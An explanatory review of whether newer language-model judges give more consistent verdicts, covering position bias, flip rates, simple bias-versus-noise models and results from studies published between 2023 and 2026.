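# Do Newer Language Models Judge More Consistently, and Does Order Bias Remain on Hard Tasks?

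## What inconsistency and position bias are, and why people expect them to shrink

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to score an answer or choose the best of several. The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. People can make these comparisons, but human judging is slow and expensive. A strong language model makes them quickly and writes out its reasons.

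Zheng and colleagues described three ways of using a language model as a judge. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. Order matters most clearly in pairwise judging, because one answer has to come first.

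Researchers now use judges for more than leaderboards. A judge can supply the reward signal for training another model, or act as a verifier that picks the best of several candidate answers (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, *JudgeBench*, 2024). Judges can also rank texts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had 12 openly available models compare arguments in pairs, then turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength such that the ratio of two strengths is the odds of one beating the other. An error by the judge puts a text or a model in the wrong place in a ranking. In training, an error does more harm because it rewards the model for the wrong thing.

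### Repeating, rewording and swapping

A language model used as a judge should give the same verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Models choose each word using probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely word and so give identical answers, but in practice it may not. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, names the batching of requests and small rounding differences in the provider's computers as possible causes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts changed at temperature 0 in judges from two model families.

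Rewording is harder to test fairly because new words can change the standard for judging. "Which answer is better?" and "Pick the better answer" mean the same thing, but adding a page of grading criteria changes the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter. A verdict that changes for that reason isn't evidence of inconsistency. Renaming the options is also a form of rewording. Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in their prompt to test whether a judge favored an answer's position or a label such as "Assistant A".

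Swapping changes the order of two answers but not their wording. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case in which the swap changes which answer the judge prefers, and notes that finding one normally takes two judgments, one in each order. A judge can flip even when its output stays the same. Mazur (2026), who built a public benchmark of position bias, gives the example of two versions of a story about a midnight bakery. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned "1" in both orders, which means it chose a different story each time.

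Yagubyan also lists disagreement between different judge models as a reliability problem. This matters to anyone choosing a judge, but two models can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency here means only a change in one judge's verdict when nothing relevant has changed.

### Three measures and ten pairs

Test-retest reliability is how much a judge agrees with itself when given the same prompt again. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer after the order of the two answers is swapped. The first-shown share is how often the judge picks the answer shown first.

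A first-shown share of 50% means no net preference only if the test shows every pair in both orders, or at least randomizes the order. Otherwise, the share also depends on how often the better answer comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that the data in the benchmark RewardBench always list the correct answer first. They shuffled the answers; without that step, a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score.

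Suppose that three invented judges each compare the same ten pairs in both orders, which makes twenty verdicts per judge, with no ties allowed.

| Judge | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Pairs where it picks the first-shown answer twice | Pairs where it picks the second-shown answer twice | Flip rate | First-shown share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
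| Q | 6 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| R | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 20 of 20, or 100% |

A pair with a stable winner always adds one first-shown pick and one second-shown pick, because the winner stands first in one order and second in the other. Only the flipped pairs can move the first-shown share away from 50%. If *a* is the share of pairs on which the judge takes the first-shown answer twice, and *b* the share on which it takes the second-shown answer twice, then

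flip rate = *a* + *b*

first-shown share = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

P and Q are equally unstable, but Q's reversals cancel out, so they don't show in its first-shown share. A share other than 50% does imply that some pairs flipped. Since *a* + *b* cannot be smaller than the difference between *a* and *b*, a first-shown share of 60% means that at least 20% of the pairs flipped, whereas a share of 50% sets no minimum.

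If we run judge R again on all twenty prompts, it picks the first answer every time, as before. Its test-retest reliability is perfect, even though its choices don't depend on what the answers contain. Someone who checks the judge only by running it twice will therefore miss its position bias. Norman and colleagues make the same point about a judge that always favours position A, and call the combination of high repeatability and strong position bias the "consistency-bias paradox".

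How a study treats ties affects its measure of consistency. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Tan and colleagues, whose pairs always contain one right answer, accepted a correct choice in one order and a tie in the other, but marked a reversal as wrong. Mazur reports flips among "decisive" pairs. A judge that is allowed to call ties can lower its flip rate by calling them in close cases, so the flip rate means little without the share of pairs on which the judge chose a winner.

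Papers also define their terms differently. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of repeated runs of a comparison that depart from the most common verdict. Norman and colleagues take the share of verdicts that favour the first option shown and report position bias as its distance from one half, so 60% and 40% both become 0.10. This leaves out the direction of the bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, keep it by separating primacy (a lean towards the first option) from recency (a lean towards the last).

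### What "newer" and "hard" can mean

People who say that newer models judge better may mean models that were released later, models that are larger or in a more expensive tier of the same generation, or models that run in a reasoning mode, where they write out extended reasoning before answering. These differences often occur together, but not always. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o, but cost less than a third as much per word of input. If it judged worse than GPT-4o, that would be evidence against the claim that later models judge better, but weak evidence about the effect of size. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven recent models to keep the comparison even, so their results describe those models without a feature that most people now associate with new models.

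"Hard" can also mean two different things. A comparison is difficult when a right answer exists but the judge often fails to find it. It is ambiguous when the two options are about equal or when there is no agreed right answer. Greater ability should help with difficult comparisons, but it may not settle ambiguous ones because there may be no right answer to find.

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to test the effect of difficulty alone. They had GPT-4o answer each of a set of demanding questions several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers little clue to which is correct. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly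 will also struggle to recognise a correct answer. Difficulty therefore depends on both the judge and the task, and they accept that their pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

To test position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same question twice, which produced pairs of answers that even people sometimes could not tell apart. Such pairs are good at exposing a judge's preference for a position, but they don't always contain a better answer for a more able judge to find.

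Some comparisons are unambiguous even when the subject is contested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of informal arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where people dispute the final conclusion but experts can still rate a single argument as strong or weak. Benchmarks for judges rarely include questions that have no agreed answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) observes that they typically pair a chosen answer with a rejected one, based on a majority vote of human raters, which leaves out questions on which people reach no consensus. Shi and colleagues treat pairs on which many LLM judges disagree as hard to judge. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it could come from difficulty or from ambiguity.

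### Grounds for expecting improvement

The simplest reason to expect inconsistency and position bias to shrink is that models are becoming more capable. A judge that understands the answers better should more often see which one is better, and so rely less on other cues, such as their order. This might not hold in less technical subjects, because training data contain plenty of bad reasoning and safety training might teach a model not to question widely accepted ideas. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) raised both worries but found that neither came true in its ranking of models. Newer models usually judged philosophical arguments better than older ones in the same tier, as did higher-tier models compared with lower-tier ones of the same generation. But better judgment on average doesn't guarantee consistency, since a model could improve on every clear case and still choose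 the first option whenever it was unsure. The forum post *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* poses this as a question to test: "Are more competent models more consistent?"

Longer reasoning is a second reason people expect inconsistency and position bias to shrink. A judge that works out what a good answer needs before looking at the candidates can compare them against a standard that does not depend on their order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) builds on this idea by having models write down their grading criteria and then apply the same criteria to every pair of answers to a question. Norman and colleagues also expected models designed to reason to show little position bias. Before testing the latest ones, they recorded a prediction that three such models would each show a position bias below 0.05.

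Developers also have a reason to fix position bias, because it is well known and easy to detect. Judging a pair again in swapped order takes only one extra call. Mazur says he built his benchmark to "shame the labs into eliminating this failure mode in future models". Training can improve judges, too. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on expert ratings of arguments came closer to the experts' judgments on arguments it had not seen. One intended use of the trained model is as a reward model.

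Early judges tended to prefer longer answers, but this fault seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, and they conclude that the problem has eased over two generations of models. The size of the drop is uncertain because they compare their own correlation, measured with a single prompt, with earlier figures of a different kind.

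### Grounds for doubt

Most language models are causal transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a judge of this kind can take the first answer into account when it processes the second, but it processes the first without the second. Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that position bias might come from this left-to-right design or from the training data.

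Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out part of the mechanism. They followed how much each token's final representation owes to every earlier token as information passes through the layers of a network. After *t* layers, the share owed to the token in place *j*, for any place after the first, is at most

*C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)^*t*

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks exponentially as layers are added, and in the limit the whole weight falls on the first token, whatever the text says. The cause is indirect influence: later tokens draw on earlier ones that have themselves already absorbed the beginning. Larger models usually have more layers, so size alone is no obvious cure. But the theorem describes a stack of attention layers without the other parts of a working model, and the first token of a judging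 prompt normally belongs to the instructions, not to either answer. Common methods of encoding position also pull the other way, towards nearby text. The result gives a reason for order to leave a mark on the computation. It does not show that the mark must decide the verdict, since training could in principle teach a model to disregard it.

Training can also create such preferences. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, distinguished a preference for a position from a preference for a label such as "A", which they call token bias. They found no regular pattern in these preferences across different sizes of model from one family trained on the same data, and telling GPT-3.5 to treat the options without bias did not remove its preference. Those models are old, but later ones show a similar preference, at least when they write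 multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that model families favour different letters for the correct answer, and that removing the letters shifts the preference towards the first position.

The last reason for doubt is that the judges' task can change as models improve. Tan and colleagues argue that better models give more sophisticated answers, which need stronger judges. A developer who once compared a good chatbot with a poor one may now be comparing two slightly different versions of the same strong model, and judges tend to flip more often on close pairs. A better judge on harder work could then show the same flip rate as its predecessor. On an old benchmark, the flip rate can fall because the pairs have become easy for the judge, even though its preference for the first option is as strong as ever on pairs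 that it cannot tell apart.

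## Why a reversed verdict does not reveal its cause

A judge may reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped because it strongly favours one position, because it could not identify the better answer, or because neither answer was better. A small mathematical model, much simpler than any real judge, illustrates why these causes are hard to tell apart.

### A bonus for the first answer

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and perceives a quality difference *d*, which is positive when A looks better and negative when B does. The judge adds a bonus *b* to whichever answer comes first. It therefore picks A if *d* + *b* is above zero when A comes first, and if *d* − *b* is above zero when B comes first.

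Suppose *b* is 0.2. If *d* is 0.3, then *d* + *b* is 0.5 and *d* − *b* is 0.1, so A wins in both orders. If *d* is 0.1, the sums are 0.3 and −0.1, so A wins only when it comes first. Without random noise, the choice flips exactly when the absolute value of *d* is smaller than that of *b*. A negative *b*, which is a bonus for the second answer, causes flips in the same way.

A test contains many pairs. If *d* varies across them along a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with standard deviation *s*, and *b* is positive, then

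flip rate = 2Φ(*b*/*s*) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

| Bonus *b* | Spread *s* | Flip rate | First-shown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 31% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 16% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16% | 58% |

The first two rows have the same bias, but the flip rate nearly quadruples because the answers look closer together. The last two rows start from the 31% case, one with half the bonus and the other with double the spread. They give the same result because only the ratio *b*/*s* matters. A developer who sees the flip rate fall from 31% to 16% therefore can't tell whether the bias fell or the judge became better at telling answers apart. The first-shown share doesn't help, because in this model every flip favours the first answer.

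The same problem arises with real judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts from the CLEAR collection, in which teachers had judged which texts were easier for students to understand. Google's Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of pairs and the larger Gemma-3-12B on 24%, and almost all the flips favoured the first text. The formula gives a *b*/*s* of about 1.23 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger. The larger model could have a quarter of the smaller model's bias, four times its spread, or some mixture of the two.

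A larger spread doesn't always mean a better judge. The spread grows if the test has wider quality gaps, if the judge responds more strongly to the same gaps, or if it more strongly favors something irrelevant, such as length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why swapping the answers cannot detect the last case. Swapping changes which answer comes first, so it can reveal a constant preference for the first answer. But the longer answer is longer in both orders, so comparisons alone cannot separate its real quality from a bonus for length.

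Stable verdicts can be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, four judges agreed with JudgeBench's answer key on only 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers' order left their choice unchanged. On the pairs where their choice changed, their verdicts in one of the two orders were right 47–51% of the time. If one answer is right, a judge that picks each answer once must be right once and wrong once, so the second range would be close to 50% whether or not flips mark the hardest pairs.

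Researchers who study human perception face a similar problem. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) studied 55 people as they practised simple listening tasks, such as choosing which of two tones was higher or louder. After correcting for bias, they found that at least 13% of the improvement on a forced-choice task came from a weaker tendency to favour one response rather than from sharper hearing.

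### What random noise can do by itself

Judges can also vary by chance. A common way to model this is the logistic rule, under which the probability of picking the first answer is

1/(1 + e^−(*g* + *b*))

where *g* is how much better the first answer looks than the second. Here *g* and *b* are measured relative to the random noise, so a *b* of 1 in this version is not five times the 0.2 used above.

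An unbiased judge that sees no difference between two answers picks at random in each order. It picks different answers in the two orders half the time, so its flip rate is 50%. A judge with a bias of *b* = 1 picks the first answer 73% of the time. It flips when it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. This considerable bias therefore adds only 11 percentage points to the flip rate on equal pairs, but someone who used 0% as the baseline would attribute all 61 points to it.

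Independent noise alone cannot push a judge's flip rate above 50%, apart from chance variation in a small sample, and the rate should be below 50% if one answer looks better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this limit in *Who Judges Matters* to interpret 9,312 verdicts by judges from four families of open models. The judges reversed 55.4% of pairs overall: 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. Gemma's rate is far too high for noise alone, while the rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, position bias or both. Across the panel, 77.8% of verdicts favoured the first answer, so in nearly all the reversals the judge chose whichever answer came first.

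Running the same prompt twice gives a more direct check on noise. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with models that judge edited images. One model, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order was swapped but on only 10.5% when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Random variation between runs can't explain a difference that large. But a strong bias also makes repeated verdicts agree more often, as it did for judge R. In the example with equal answers, two runs in the same order disagree 50% of the time without bias and 39% of the time when *b* is 1.

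The direction of a judge's flips can help distinguish bias from noise when their number cannot. Under the logistic rule, pairs on which the judge picks the first answer twice are e^(2*b*) times as common as pairs on which it picks the second answer twice, whatever the quality gap. On the CLEAR texts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 22% and 20% of pairs, rates that Brocai and Becker could not distinguish statistically. But 61% of nano's flips favoured the first text, compared with 97% of mini's. If the rule holds, *b* is about 0.2 for nano and 1.7 for mini, so nano's flips look mostly like noise and mini's mostly like bias. Mini was also the better judge, in that its ranking of the texts had a correlation of 0.825 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.691 for nano.

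Position bias can also make a judge look less discerning than it is. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also fitted a logistic model of this kind to real judges, proved that averaging the verdicts from both orders only partly fixes this, even though neither answer then benefits from its position. The remaining loss depends on *D*, the difference between how often a judge picks the first and the second of two equally good answers. For pairs of nearly equal quality, the averaged verdicts respond to quality only 1 − *D*² times as strongly as the judge itself does. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so its averaged verdicts show about 36% of its true sensitivity.

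### Three explanations and what they predict

Flips could come from limited ability, which makes the comparison difficult for the judge, from ambiguity, or from a standing position preference. In the model, a standing position preference is a *b* that stays away from zero whatever the judge's ability. The table shows the effect each cause would have alone, except that the entry for position preference assumes the judge could otherwise tell the answers apart.

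| Explanation | Newer judge, same pairs | Same judge, harder or closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | Fewer flips and more correct choices, as the judge sees the gap more clearly | More flips and more errors; flips approach 50% and favour neither position |
| Standing position preference | Fewer flips if the judge sees larger gaps, but the same lean on pairs that still look equal | More flips, mostly towards one position; the rate can exceed 50% |
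| Ambiguity | Little change if the judge must choose; more ties if it may call them | More flips as the options approach equality, with no favoured position |

All three explanations predict more flips on the pairs that a benchmark is likely to label as hard, so finding more flips there is weak evidence for any one of them.

Position bias does not necessarily shrink as models become more capable. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separated three judges' preference for an answer's content, which follows the answer when the order changes, from their preference for a position, which stays the same whichever answer is there. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model leaned slightly towards the second answer, by about the same amount. A Nemotron model's preference for the first answer was stronger than its preference for content. These results did not support a steady link between capability and position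 bias, though three judges are too few to rule one out.

Ambiguity is hard to detect when the judge is not allowed to call a tie. Suppose that forced choices favour A over B by 60% to 40%. The judge might really consider A better 60% of the time, or it might consider A better 30% of the time, B better 20% of the time and the two equal the other 50%, and split those ties 60 to 40. Both cases produce identical data, and *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of forced-choice data can separate them. The paper also shows that a researcher with access to the judge's probabilities in both orders can recover the preference and the position bias separately, because swapping the order changes the sign of the bias but not of the preference. A single pair of verdicts contains much less information. In the noise-free model, a flip establishes only that *d* was smaller than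 *b* in size.

### Why the causes act together

In the noise-free model, a verdict flips only if the judge has a bonus (the bias) and perceives a difference too small to overcome it (the difficulty). Removing either the bias or the difficulty could prevent the same flip, so the share of flips due to bias and the share due to difficulty don't have to add up to 100%.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows how position bias and the difference in quality between two answers together affect a verdict. The experiment used tasks with five requirements and controlled how many more of them one answer met than the other. When two differently worded answers met the same requirements, Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. When one answer met one more requirement, the model picked it 61% of the time. With a difference of five, it picked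 the better answer every time. Its position bias would therefore have gone unnoticed in a test with only the widest gaps, while one with only equal pairs would have made it look unable to judge.

Ambiguity can add to the effect, because when two answers are equally good, even a small preference for one position can settle the choice. The judge could call a tie instead, but whether it does depends partly on its instructions. When Usami and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5-32B, a stricter prompt, the share of verdicts on equal pairs that named a winner fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model's success rate fell from 94% to 50%, because it called ties there too. Usami and colleagues could not tell whether the prompt had only made the model more cautious or had made it worse at seeing the difference. A model of flips that includes ties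 would need at least one more quantity, for how large a difference the judge requires before it names a winner.

### Where the model is too simple

The model gives each judge a single *b*, but a judge's position preference can vary from one pair to the next. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) tested this by correcting models for their overall preference for one position, then measuring how far the probabilities still moved when the order changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. When FlanT5-11B, an older model from Google, chose the more coherent of two summaries, the correction reduced this movement from 0.42 to 0.16. For Llama-2-7B, the movement fell only from 0.30 to 0.29. A single *b* therefore accounts for much of the first model's sensitivity to order but almost none of the second's. The paper concluded that some of the bias depends on the particular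 input.

The direction of order bias can even change from one set of texts to another. When Brocai and Becker moved from the CLEAR texts to student essays, four of their six judges switched from favouring the first text in their flips to favouring the second. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of flips that favoured the first text dropped from 97% to 3%. Later experiments suggest that the direction can also depend on how good the options are.

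If the direction can also change within one set of texts, the earlier comparison of the two GPT models is weaker than it looked. Nano's flips on the CLEAR texts split 61% to 39%. A noisy judge with a slight lean could produce that split, but so could a judge with strong preferences whose direction varies from pair to pair.

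## The first measurements, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, a popular way to compare chatbots was to have GPT-4 score their answers to the 80 questions of the Vicuna Benchmark. The prompt told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its verdict. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this instruction worked by running every comparison in both orders, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) as judges. They compared the open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, a fairly close match, and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model.

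| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdict changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

The order of the answers alone could decide which chatbot won. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 questions when its answer came second, but on only 2 when it came first. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer instead. The last column counts any change of verdict, even from a win to a tie, so it can exceed the flip rate.

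GPT-4 changed its verdict less often than ChatGPT on both sets, and both judges did so less often on the unequal set. But ChatGPT still changed its verdict on more than half of the unequal pairs, while GPT-4 rarely did, so the same pairs can be hard for one judge and easy for another.

People also found the close set hard. Three of the researchers labelled it, and each agreed with the majority label on only 71.7% of questions on average, even though their own vote counted towards it. Some pairs probably had no clearly better answer, so ambiguity may explain part of GPT-4's 46.3%.

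Changing the prompt affected consistency about as much as changing the judge. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score both answers, it changed its verdict on 82.5% of the close pairs after they swapped the order of the answers. The rate fell to 50.0% when they asked it to name the better answer instead, and to 35.0% when they had it explain its reasons before scoring and combined three such runs. The 35.0% rate is lower than GPT-4's rate with the original prompt.

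### Two answers from the same model

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, one pair for each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench. The judges could call a tie.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
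| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

GPT-4 was again the most consistent judge, though swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on about a third of pairs. Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer instead, while GPT-4's consistency barely changed.

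GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in the test by Zheng and colleagues but the second in the test by Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts, and Wang's asked for scores. Asking for scores doesn't explain the opposite results, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first answer when Zheng's team asked for them too. Neither study therefore measured a fixed property of GPT-3.5.

Consistency could also improve without better judgment. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

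Verdicts stayed the same after the swap in 86% of cases in mathematics and coding, but in only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. The high figure for mathematics is surprising because judges often made mistakes in that subject. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. The test was small, but it shows how a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge may make the same mistake in both orders when a comparison is difficult, and may change its verdict when the question is open-ended and has no single right answer.

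### Fifteen judges and three measures

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these early studies. They tested 15 judges from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a benchmark for software development. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed alternative, written by Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench and by a person for DevBench. Shi and colleagues reported over 150,000 judgments in total.

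Their first measure, repetition stability, shows whether a judge repeats itself. They ran a sample of identical prompts three times at temperature 1, took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict on each prompt, and averaged these shares. The resulting scores look higher than they are. With two options and three runs, the most common verdict always gets at least two votes, so a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75. A more intuitive figure is the chance that two of the three runs disagree, which is at most

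2 × (1 − repetition stability)

GPT-4 scored 0.97 for consistency across repeated runs on MT-Bench, so two runs disagreed at most about 6% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, so random variation between runs cannot explain most of those changes. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found that two judges were likewise stable across repeated runs but showed position bias.

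The second measure, position consistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. It equals one minus the flip rate if the judge never calls a tie. The paper's main text says ties were allowed only on DevBench, but an appendix says they were allowed only on MT-Bench.

Preference fairness, the third measure, gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to 1, when it always picks the second. Let *p* be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer twice, and *r* the share on which it picks the second answer twice. Shi and colleagues multiply each share by its portion of all the reversals and subtract, which looks elaborate but simplifies:

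*r* × *r*/(*p* + *r*) − *p* × *p*/(*p* + *r*) = *r* − *p*

This is the difference that moves the first-shown share away from 50%, but with the sign reversed. Like that share, it does not show flips that cancel out.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 76% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
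| GPT-4-Turbo | 75% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 76% | 84% | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show why the table needs both measures. The model had almost no net lean on MT-Bench, yet 18% of its verdicts changed. It leaned clearly towards the second answer on DevBench.

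The differences between judges grew in a harder format, where they chose the best of three answers instead of two. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the same winner in both orders 76% of the time with two answers, and in all three orders 68% of the time with three. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Some decline was likely even if the bias stayed the same, because a judge has more chances to contradict itself with three orders than with two.

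Shi and colleagues then used regression to find what predicted consistency. On MT-Bench, leaving out either the judge's identity or the quality gap raised the unexplained variation by about 25%. On DevBench, leaving out the judge's identity raised it by 153%, compared with 24% for the quality gap. Answer length hardly mattered.

### A quality gap measured by the judges themselves

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was wider, but they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. Suppose a system wins a share *w* of its comparisons in both orders and loses a share *l* in both orders. Shi and colleagues counted everything else, including reversals, as a tie. Their quality gap is then

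|*w* − *l*|/2

Consistency is at least *w* + *l*, so it is at least twice the gap. A wide measured gap therefore guarantees high consistency, whatever the answers are like.

For example, suppose one system gives the better answer to all of 100 questions. A judge that always picks that system's answer would produce a gap of 0.5. A judge that picks it in both orders on only 40 questions, and changes its pick when the order is swapped on the other 60, would produce a gap of 0.2. The answers are the same in both cases, but the two systems look closer in quality because the second judge is less consistent.

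Shi and colleagues counted reversals because leaving them out would have removed many of the pairs they most wanted to study, those with answers of similar quality. But their method may make the link between quality gap and consistency look stronger than it is. A result from Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. They found that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the two answers' scores differed by one point or less and was fairly stable when they differed by three or more. Those scores came from a model, not from people, and a small change in the scores is enough to reverse a narrow lead.

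Better evidence comes from comparisons in which researchers chose the unequal systems beforehand. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. Wang's comparison of Vicuna with Alpaca and ChatGPT shows a similar pattern. So the finding that close pairs cause more reversals does not depend on the circular measure.

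### Disagreement among judges

Shi and colleagues also counted how many judges disagreed with the most common verdict on each prompt, and used this number as a rough measure of difficulty. On more than half of the MT-Bench prompts, at most three of the 15 judges disagreed, and on fewer than 2%, eight or more did. With only two options, at most seven of 15 valid verdicts could differ from the most common one, so the wider splits suggest that the appendix is right and MT-Bench allowed ties.

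Disagreement among judges does not show whether a pair of answers is difficult or ambiguous. If the judges guess, they will split about evenly both when one answer contains an error too subtle for any of them to find and when the two answers are equally good.

Agreement between judges can also mislead. If most judges lean towards the second answer, they will agree on a pair that none of them can tell apart, and the pair will be counted as easy. They can also share a mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve some simple mathematics problems on its own but graded them wrongly after reading the candidates' answers, and that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness. Models from the same family often agree, too. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o agreed with one another on more than 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, excluding ties, so their verdicts are not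 independent.

Telling a hard comparison from an ambiguous one requires evidence from outside the panel. A verified solution can show that one answer is right. If experts still disagree after checking both answers carefully, there may be no better answer. Shi and colleagues proposed their count partly to avoid needing human labels, so it could not provide this evidence.

### Newer, larger and better-trained judges

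Every judge in the study by Shi and colleagues saw the same MT-Bench answers, which allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. Among OpenAI's models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most consistent, at 82%, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini at 75–76%. Anthropic's models improved, from 70% for Claude 3 Opus to 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later. In an additional test, Meta's newer Llama-4-Scout scored 79% on MT-Bench but only 12% on DevBench, where the older Llama-3.3-70B scored 89%. Scout's fairness score on DevBench was 0.88, so practically all its reversals favoured the second answer.

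Training for the task could matter more than size. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 human votes comparing chatbots' answers, and its consistency rose from about 16% to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's. Some of this gain came from fixing its output format, since before this training the model often gave verdicts that the software could not read.

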